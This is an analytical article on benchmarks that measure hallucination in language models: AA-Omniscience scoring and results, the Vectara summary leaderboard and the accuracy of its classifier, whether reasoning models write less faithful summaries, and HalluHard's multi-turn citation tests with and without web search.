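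Stated thresholds also differ from normal use, as Kalai and colleagues accept, because people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model might learn to follow the threshold in a test and still guess in conversation. Kalai and colleagues still see a use for tests without a stated threshold, which can measure whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be. A benchmark that marks answers only as correct, wrong or declined gives the same penalty for inventing the meaning of an acronym as for giving the wrong weight limit for a lift, although the first error is much less harmful.

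## Hard knowledge questions with the option to decline: AA-Omniscience

Kalai and colleagues argued that penalties for wrong answers would change little until the leaderboards that developers follow adopted them. At least one such leaderboard now has. Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, bases 15% of its Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability, on AA-Omniscience. This is a closed-book test of hard factual questions. Models may decline any of them, and wrong answers lower their scores.

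### How the questions are made

Jackson and colleagues, who built the test at Artificial Analysis, started from current sources such as official software documentation and well-known reference works. An automated process running on GPT-5 wrote questions from these sources, then revised or discarded them. Each question had to have one short answer, such as a name, date or number, that only an expert would be likely to know. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the process narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the day the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests memory of a web page rather than knowledge of Python.

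Jackson and colleagues also tested every question on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. Because the questions were chosen partly because models fail them, the published rates are a poor guide to how often a model errs on everyday questions.

The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Together these fields account for 44% of US wages. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries.

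The original set had 6,000 questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced it with version 1.1, which has 3,000. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty or ambiguous ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Artificial Analysis again publishes some of the questions, so developers might train on them. A model trained that way should score higher on the public questions than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports an average difference of only 0.2 points across 86 models and a correlation of 0.991 between the two sets of scores.

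### The instruction and the four grades

The model receives the question without documents or tools. It is instructed to give only the answer, but to make it clear if it does not know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instructions do not include the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model has to choose its own confidence threshold, unlike in the experiments where Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty.

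A grader, currently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then gives each answer one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, whose reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton.

| Grade | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
| Partly correct | 25 |
| Wrong | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking" |

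The grader's 2025 instructions include examples of how to grade borderline cases. In one, a model is asked who devised a well-known thought experiment in philosophy and replies that it does not know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply is graded "not attempted", so a guess hedged in this way neither gains nor loses points. In another, a model gives "1.5" for a software version whose full number is 1.5.0. This is graded "wrong", so some of the answers counted as hallucinations on this test are incomplete rather than invented.

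The instructions are not fully consistent. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when it is 28 million. This has a limited effect on the net score, because a partly correct answer scores zero.

Artificial Analysis runs the questions once per model. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005 in the net score. If they measured this before multiplying the score by 100, that is less than half a point.

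### From four counts to three scores

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, w the number of wrong ones and d the number of questions declined. The three scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + w + d)

hallucination rate = w / (p + w + d)

net score = 100 · (c − w) / (c + p + w + d)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Jackson and colleagues called it the Omniscience Index. The wrong answers as a share of all questions follow from the other two figures:

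wrong share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort level ("max"), attempted 93.4% of the questions in the original set, with an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The model therefore did not answer 32.8% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of those, or 23.8% of the whole test. Its net score was 67.2 − 23.8 = 43.4. Correct and wrong answers add up to 91.0%, so the other 2.4% it attempted must have been partly correct. It declined the remaining 6.6%.

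This model's hallucination rate is thus 24%, 25% or 73%, depending on whether its wrong answers are divided by all questions, attempted questions or questions without a correct answer. Artificial Analysis publishes the highest figure, 72.6%, and describes it as the share of missed questions that the model attempted. That description is slightly inaccurate, because the share would be 80% if partly correct answers counted as attempts.

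### The first results, November 2025

When Jackson and colleagues launched the test, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arrived shortly afterwards and took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, except for the net scores of Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro.

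| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

Gemini 3 Pro had both the highest hallucination rate and the highest net score of these five models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models at launch, but gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which Jackson and colleagues thought might favour OpenAI's models, but it still had a negative score.

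The leading model varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 was best in business, and Grok 4 was best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper xAI model, came seventh in the science domain but sixteenth overall.

### Results in December 2026

The best net score on the original questions rose quickly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40, seven points above the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and attributed the gain mainly to higher accuracy. In August, shortly after Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader, Fable 5 scored 43 and Claude Opus 5 scored 37. Fable 5.1 followed in September. It gave more correct answers than Fable 5 but also more wrong ones, and tied with it.

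In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the three highest net scores on version 1.1, each at a different effort level. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the net score.

| Claude Fable 5.2, effort level | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Implied hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 67 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Xhigh | 65 | 78% | about 13% | about 59% |
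| High | 64 | 77% | about 13% | about 57% |

Because the published scores are whole numbers, each rate in the last column could be off by about six points. The extra effort brought slightly more correct answers and had no clear effect on the hallucination rate. Some of the answers in Fable 5.2's results came from another Claude model, because Anthropic's default setting passes on requests that its safety checks flag. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly scientific questions from tests such as AA-Omniscience.

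Other developers' models had the lowest hallucination rates on the same date. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both had 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model from the American company Liquid AI, at 8%.

Effort level seems to matter more for Gemini 4 Carbon than for Fable 5.2. Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese news report published the day after the launch, reports a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon, up from Argon's 4%. The figure probably refers to the high setting, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) used for its launch results. Five days later, Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the frontier model "least likely to hallucinate". Both reports can be right only if they refer to different effort levels.

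Carbon at high effort led AA-Omniscience when it launched on 28 October. It has since dropped below all three Fable 5.2 settings, so its net score can be no higher than about 64. Given its hallucination rate of 11%, its accuracy is at most 68%, and it answers between 3.5% and 11% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.2 at max effort gives at least ten percentage points more correct answers than Carbon, and probably somewhat more wrong ones. It scores higher overall with a penalty of one point per wrong answer.

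### Each model is judged on its own failures

Two models' hallucination rates can differ far more than their numbers of false answers. Suprmind, an AI software vendor, compiled Artificial Analysis's scores in early November 2026. It listed Claude Fable 5.1 with a hallucination rate of 70% and an accuracy of 68.4%, close to the figures Artificial Analysis had published in September. Qwen3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a hallucination rate of 27% and an accuracy of 29.5%.

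| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Qwen3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4% | 29.5% |
| Wrong, of questions without a correct answer | 70% | 27% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 22% | 19% |
| Wrong, of correct and wrong answers | 24% | 39% |
| Net score | 46 | 10 |

Fable 5.1's published hallucination rate is more than twice that of Qwen3.8 Max. Measured over all questions, the two models hallucinate at nearly the same rate, and when they do give an answer, Qwen3.8 Max's is more likely to be wrong.

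A heavier penalty for wrong answers would lower Fable 5.1's score slightly more than Qwen3.8 Max's, because Fable 5.1 gives slightly more wrong answers. But Qwen3.8 Max would overtake it only if the penalty exceeded 12 points per wrong answer. Both models would then score far below zero, worse than a model that declined every question.

The published rates are hard to compare because they apply to different questions. Fable 5.1's rate covers the 32% of questions it missed, and Qwen3.8 Max's covers the 70% it missed. If both took the same test, at least 39% of all questions are ones that Fable 5.1 answered correctly and Qwen3.8 Max missed. These make up more than half of the questions behind Qwen3.8 Max's rate but don't count toward Fable 5.1's. The two rates cannot show how either model would behave on the questions the other missed. A fairer test of caution would use only questions that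 both models missed.

The rate can also rise when a model answers more questions correctly. In the earlier example of 50 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 refusals, the rate was 40%. If a later version correctly answers 20 of the declined questions and otherwise behaves the same, its rate is 20/30, or 67%, although it gives no more wrong answers.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, while wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. If the number of wrong answers had stayed the same, the rate would still have risen to 67.1%, because Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly. About 3.5 points of the nine-point rise therefore came from the increase in correct answers, and 5.5 from the increase in wrong ones.

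Oddly, this means a model can lose points on the Intelligence Index by correctly answering a question it would otherwise have declined. The index does not use the net score. It gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to one minus the hallucination rate. Fable 5.2 at max effort gives roughly 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 refusals per 100 questions. If a model with that record answered one of the nine correctly instead of declining, its accuracy would rise by one point, which would add 0.10 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14, for a net loss of 0.04 points.

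News reports sometimes use the wrong denominator when defining the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These add up to 142%, which is impossible under that definition because correct and wrong answers can't total more than 100% of all answers.

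### Low rates from models that know little

A model that declines almost every question gets a low hallucination rate, as the small Llama model did in *HalluLens*. Very small models also have some of the lowest rates on AA-Omniscience. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters from the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB, as having the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%. Caution is useful in such a small model, but a low rate does not show that it can answer the questions people ask.

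Google's Gemini 4 models also have low rates, but not because they decline nearly every question. A model that did so would have a net score close to zero, and Gemini 4 Carbon led AA-Omniscience in October.

One weakness of the net score is that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues noted that no model did this, since the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%. They suggested that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 and beat one that declined them all.

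AA-Omniscience contributes 15 points to the Intelligence Index, five of them for not hallucinating. A model that declined every question would receive all five of those points. Fable 5.2 at max effort receives about ten of the 15.

### Developers and countries

In Suprmind's compilation from early November 2026, hallucination rates ran from about 27% to 94% for Chinese models and from about 4% to 92% for American ones. The American range starts lower because of Google's Gemini 4 models, and the Chinese range would start near 1% if it included MiniCPM5-1B. Rates vary far more within each country than between the two.

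The following figures come from different dates and both versions of the test, so small differences between them mean little.

| Country | Developer | Model | Date and version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Google | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | December 2026, v1.1 | 4% |
| United States | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025, v1 | 88% |
| United States | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | December 2026, v1.1 | about 57% |
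| United States | Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025, v1 | 26% |
| United States | OpenAI | GPT-5 (high) | November 2025, v1 | 81% |
| United States | xAI | Grok 4 | November 2025, v1 | 64% |
| United States | Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | November 2025, v1 | 51% |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen3.8 Max | early November 2026 | 27% |
| China | OpenBMB | MiniCPM5-1B | August 2026, v1 | 1% |
| Canada | Cohere | Command A+ | August 2026, v1 | 14% |

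Hallucination rates at launch differed widely by developer. Anthropic's models had the three lowest, at 26%, 48% and 48%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort had 81%. Both companies work in the same country, and their models answered the same questions under the same grader, so the gap more likely reflects how each company trained its models to treat uncertainty.

But developers' rankings change from one generation to the next. Google's hallucination rate fell from 88% with Gemini 3 Pro to 4% with Gemini 4 Argon in less than a year. The question set and grader changed in between, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) also attributed part of the model's gains on the Intelligence Index to fewer hallucinations.

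Anthropic's rate moved the other way on the original questions, rising from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to about 62% for Claude Opus 5 and 73% for Fable 5.1. However, wrong answers fell from 31% of all questions for Claude 4.1 Opus to 24% for both newer models. The published rate rose because the number of questions the models failed to answer correctly, including those they declined, fell faster than the number they answered wrongly.

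The 4% and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that effort level can change a single model's result by several points. Comparing an American model at medium effort with a Chinese model at its highest setting would therefore mix the effect of effort with any effect of country.

A fair estimate of a country effect would compare models of similar accuracy and release date, at similar effort levels, from several developers in each country. Even then, the test's English questions and mostly English-language sources could lower the accuracy of models trained on more Chinese text. The effect on their hallucination rate is harder to predict, because it depends on whether they decline the unfamiliar questions.

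A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to hallucination on this test. China's Qwen3.8 Max declines far more readily than the American Fable 5.1, and Command A+, from the Canadian developer Cohere, had a lower hallucination rate than either.

### Model size and general ability

Among models with published weights, accuracy rises clearly with the number of parameters. Jackson and colleagues found this when the benchmark launched, and Artificial Analysis still described the relationship as strong in June 2026. This relationship fits the idea that a model needs capacity to store rare facts. Jackson and colleagues suggested that size may also explain why Grok 4 was the most accurate model when the benchmark launched, since Elon Musk, the head of xAI, had said it has three trillion parameters.

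Hallucination rates did not fall consistently as models got larger. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than the larger Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot because it guessed less. Nvidia's 9-billion and 49-billion-parameter models also outscored models of similar or greater size. Developers can train a small model to decline questions it can't answer, so its size limits its accuracy much more than its ability to avoid guessing.

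Jackson and colleagues also compared the net score with the Intelligence Index, which at launch combined ten tests other than AA-Omniscience. MiniMax M2, from the Chinese company MiniMax, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did well on those tests but had high hallucination rates and poor net scores. Llama 3.1 405B had a lower hallucination rate and a better net score than either, though by then it lagged behind newer models on general tasks. Models that were good at coding or mathematics were not reliably willing to decline questions.

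A similar comparison today would be less informative, because the Intelligence Index includes AA-Omniscience. A model that hallucinates less gains index points for that reason alone, so the two scores should agree somewhat even if factual reliability were unrelated to other abilities. They can still diverge. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 scored four points higher than Fable 5 on the index, but its net score on AA-Omniscience was the same.

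Jackson and colleagues suggest that a cautious model with little knowledge, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, could work well with a search tool because it would recognise when to look something up. This is plausible, but AA-Omniscience measures whether models decline to answer when they have no tools, so it cannot show whether they would search when they should or use the results faithfully.

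## Summaries of documents and long conversations: Vectara and HalluHard

People often give a model the facts it needs, for example by attaching a report and asking for a summary. The model can still hallucinate by adding something the report does not support. AA-Omniscience cannot detect this, because its questions come without documents. The best-known test that can is the Hallucination Leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents. HalluHard, a newer and harder benchmark, requires a model to cite a source for its factual claims over several turns of conversation.

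### How Vectara scores a summary

Vectara gives each model articles from a private set, one at a time, and asks for a concise summary of each. The summary must not include inferences or outside knowledge, and can be at most 20% of the article's length. A classifier called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) then compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, which Vectara counts as hallucinations.

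Vectara's hallucination rate is per summary rather than per claim, which puts models that write longer summaries at a disadvantage. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, so readers can at least check whether models with high rates also write longer summaries.

If a text is unreadable or insufficient, the model may reply with a fixed sentence saying that it cannot summarise it, and Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination rate. A model could lower its rate by refusing the hardest articles, so Vectara also reports an answer rate, the share of articles the model summarised. Its list of the 25 best models at the launch of the current version included only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

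Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that an earlier version of the leaderboard counted any response of five words or fewer as a refusal. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that a search system has fetched.) They also point out that a model could avoid hallucination by copying parts of the article. The test measures faithfulness but not whether a summary is useful.

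### How often the classifier is wrong

Tamber and colleagues, who work at Vectara and three universities, tested HHEM-2.1-Open, the version of the classifier behind the leaderboard at the time, on summaries that people had labelled. It has only 110 million parameters. The table gives its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries it catches and the share of faithful summaries it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. The last column gives GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on the same task with the best of three prompts.

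| Labelled summaries | HHEM-2.1-Open | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| RAGTruth | 64.4% | 85.1% |
| TofuEval | 69.4% | 81.6% |
| FaithBench | 52.6% | 62.5% |
| Average | 65.8% | 77.4% |

Both graders would do better on ordinary summaries than they did on FaithBench. FaithBench contains 75 articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed, and HHEM and GPT-4o were both used to select them. But HHEM's results on the other three sets are also modest.

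These errors can change the order of models on a leaderboard. FaithBench has human labels for summaries by ten models, which gives 45 pairs to compare. The HHEM leaderboard put 16 of those pairs in the opposite order to the human labels, while Tamber and colleagues' alternative, FaithJudge, got six wrong. FaithJudge shows a grading model other summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them, before asking it to judge a new one. This requires people to label several summaries of every article first, which would be a large task for thousands of articles.

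False alarms do the most damage when real hallucinations are rare:

measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. A model with a true hallucination rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of its flagged summaries would be faithful. A model with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 13.5%, which is proportionally much closer to its true rate.

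The current leaderboard uses a later, commercial version of the classifier, which DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* identifies as HHEM-2.3. This version may well be more accurate than the open one, so Tamber and colleagues' figures are a reason to be cautious about small differences between models, not an estimate of the current classifier's error.

### From 1,000 short documents to 7,700 longer articles

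Until late 2025 the leaderboard used about 1,000 short documents from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. The median document was about 217 words long, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer. Eventually the best models scored so close together that the test could hardly separate them. A rate of 1.4% on 1,000 documents means 14 flagged summaries, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

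Vectara replaced them with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. It classes about half as high-complexity texts, such as a technical manual describing how a chip's input pins determine its start-up mode. Hallucination rates were consistently higher for these texts and tended to rise with article length.

GPT-5's hallucination rate rose from 1.4% on the old documents to about 15% on the new articles. The harder material probably explains most of the increase, but Vectara also rewrote the prompt and switched from the open classifier to the commercial one. Old rates can't be converted into new ones with a single multiplier, because the change differed between models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 14.3% on the old documents and above 10% on the new articles, and a tenfold increase like GPT-5's would have put it above 100%.

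The next table gives results on the new articles. All the results date from the launch in late 2025 except Gemini 4 Argon's, which is from 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Hallucination rate, of summaries written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Argon | about 12% |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |
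| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5 | about 15% |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b | above 10% |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4 | above 10% |
| IBM | United States | Granite 4 | slightly above 3.3% |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large | slightly above 3.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 | slightly above 3.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | above 10% |

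Google and DeepSeek each have models at both ends of the table, so the developer does not predict the hallucination rate well. General ability does not predict it either. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, about a quarter of the rate of Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's most capable model.

### Do reasoning models write less faithful summaries?

Most of the models above 10% reason before they answer, which seems to support a claim Vectara first made in early 2025. It reported in *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* that DeepSeek's new reasoning model was less faithful than the model it was built on. Its follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, compared four pairs of models on the old documents.

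| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 3.9% | R1: 14.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct: 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview: 16.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 1.5% | o1: 2.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 1.8% |

The reasoning model did worse in every pair, but the gap was large only in the two Chinese pairs. With about 1,000 documents, the gaps in the American pairs are about nine summaries for OpenAI and five for Google, and could be due to chance.

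Vectara then tested whether the reasoning itself caused R1's errors. It added R1's reasoning for each article to V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. If reasoning text led a model away from its source, V3 should have done worse in both cases.

The remaining possible cause is the training that turned V3 into R1. Vectara's Ofer Mendelevitch told Semafor, in *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, that a developer who trains a model for reasoning has to make sure it keeps its other abilities, and that DeepSeek had not done this well enough. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, a set of slides from the National University of Singapore, also attributes the problem to reinforcement learning. The slides list unstable training updates, randomness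 in the model's outputs, and a tendency to settle on a flawed strategy that earns enough reward to persist. They propose rewarding the factual accuracy of each reasoning step as well as the final answer.

Many of R1's additions were also true. Given a short article about the show *Weekly Idol*, R1 called it "South Korean", which is correct but not in the article. Summarizing an article about a police raid, it wrote "cannabis" where the article had only "plants". Vectara calls such additions benign and suggests that R1 was "overhelping".

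To check this, five people reviewed 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged either R1's summary or V3's, but not both.

| Summaries by | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

Nearly all of the difference between the models came from benign additions. Errors that a reader would object to were about equally common, at 13 and 12. The sample is small and Vectara chose it for disagreement, so these are not general rates. In this sample, the HHEM classifier also favoured V3. It agreed with the reviewers on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's, which implies that it missed at least nine of V3's 19 hallucinations. R1's 14.3% hallucination rate overstates how misleading its summaries were for most readers, though a lawyer who wants a strict summary of a contract may object even to true additions.

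Later models weaken the claim further. GPT-5, a reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on the old documents, no worse than GPT-4o's 1.5%. OpenAI's models show the same change in a second test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests from Google, scored models on how well their long answers stayed within a given document. OpenAI's older reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 36.2% and 29.3%, below the 45.6% of GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and GPT-5 mini 58.3%.

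On Vectara's newer articles, by contrast, the reasoning models named at launch had hallucination rates above 10%, while several simpler models stayed near 3%. But those models also differ in training, size and summary length. A cleaner test would compare one model with reasoning on and off on the same long articles. The evidence on closed-book questions is also mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek reported better SimpleQA results for R1, while OpenAI reported more hallucination for o3. Reasoning alone does not seem to make a model unfaithful, but some ways of training a model to reason probably do.

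### HalluHard: conversations with citations

Summarising is a limited test because the model handles one document in one turn. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is designed to be closer to how people use chatbots for research, and to remain difficult for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000.

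Another model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up question, then a second one, so each conversation has three turns. Every question carries an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. The grading then runs in four steps:

1. A model extracts individual claims from each answer, together with the source cited for each. Five claims per answer go forward.
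2. A planning model searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds, opening full web pages and PDFs as well as reading search snippets.
3. The system selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Outside programming, HalluHard's hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that are hallucinated. Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the grader looks instead for packages, imports and functions that do not exist. One such error marks the whole answer as hallucinated, and the rate is the share of answers marked this way. HalluHard's average over the four fields therefore combines rates per claim with a rate per answer.

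Two postgraduate students checked the grader on about 120 claims from the research questions. It agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, so part of the disagreement reflects claims that are hard to judge.

The table gives average rates without web search, with each model at its default effort level.

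| Model | Country | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | United States | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | China | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | China | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.7, thinking | China | 77.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2, thinking | China | 80.1% |
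| GPT-5 nano | United States | 85.1% |

These rates measure how often a reader who followed a citation would fail to find support for the claim. A true claim counts as a hallucination if it is attached to the wrong paper or includes a detail the cited paper doesn't mention, so the rates do not mean that most of what the models wrote was false. Without web search, a model has to reproduce both the fact and where it was published from its training.

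Larger and newer models did better within each American model family. The hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The smallest American models did about as badly as the Chinese ones, so the table reflects general ability at least as much as the developer's country.

Fan and colleagues ran some models in HalluHard both with and without reasoning, a comparison missing from Vectara's results. Reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate by 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and 5 for GPT-5.2, and made no real difference for DeepSeek-V3.2. More reasoning effort did not reliably lower the rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings. Both models cited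 more sources as effort rose, which gave them more opportunities for error.

HalluHard's developers changed both the questions and the grader later in 2026, so newer entries on its leaderboard are not comparable with these figures.

### How early errors carry forward

In the three fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the conversation history. A model receives its earlier answers along with each new question, so a made-up reference in the first answer becomes part of the text it builds on. Depending on the model and field, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later.

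The repeated references are direct evidence that errors persist, but this persistence may not explain the whole rise. Follow-up questions also tend to require more detail, which is harder to support from memory. To separate the two effects, a tester could correct the first answer and rerun the later turns.

In programming, by contrast, hallucination rates fell over the conversation. Users usually begin with a broad request and then ask for a particular fix, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent functions.

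In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure facts and invented ones. Models usually declined to answer when an artwork or paper did not exist, but often guessed about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title does not appear in the training data, while an obscure real one appears enough for the model to attempt an answer. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing, since a guess about a real item has some chance of being right.

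### What web search changes

With web search, models can answer nearly all the questions on some older tests. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and search, while Kalai and colleagues measured 49% for GPT-5 without search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room left for improvement.

Search helps less on long answers about well-documented subjects, because models already make few errors there. With browsing enabled, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate fell from 1.1% to 0.7% on questions about concepts, from 1.4% to 0.8% on questions about objects, and from 3.7% to 1.0% on FActScore, a test based on biographies, according to OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

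HalluHard gives a less comfortable picture. The table shows its rates without and then with web search.

| Field | GPT-5.2, thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

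Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by about 16 points, which reversed their ranking. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming rose slightly with search, but these increases were small enough that they could be due to chance. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* puts both models' rates with search at about 30%, but that is accurate only for Claude.

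On the research questions, Fan and colleagues distinguished claims whose source was wrong or missing from claims that the source did not support, though a claim can fall into both groups.

| Failure, share of claims | GPT-5.2: without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5: without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Source wrong or missing | 28.1% → 6.4% | 38.6% → 7.0% |
| Source does not support the claim | 73.8% → 51.6% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

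Search almost eliminated invented references, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond what the cited source supported. This kind of error is harder for a user to notice, because the link works and the paper is on the right subject. One cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from search results, so they may have written about papers they had not read in full.

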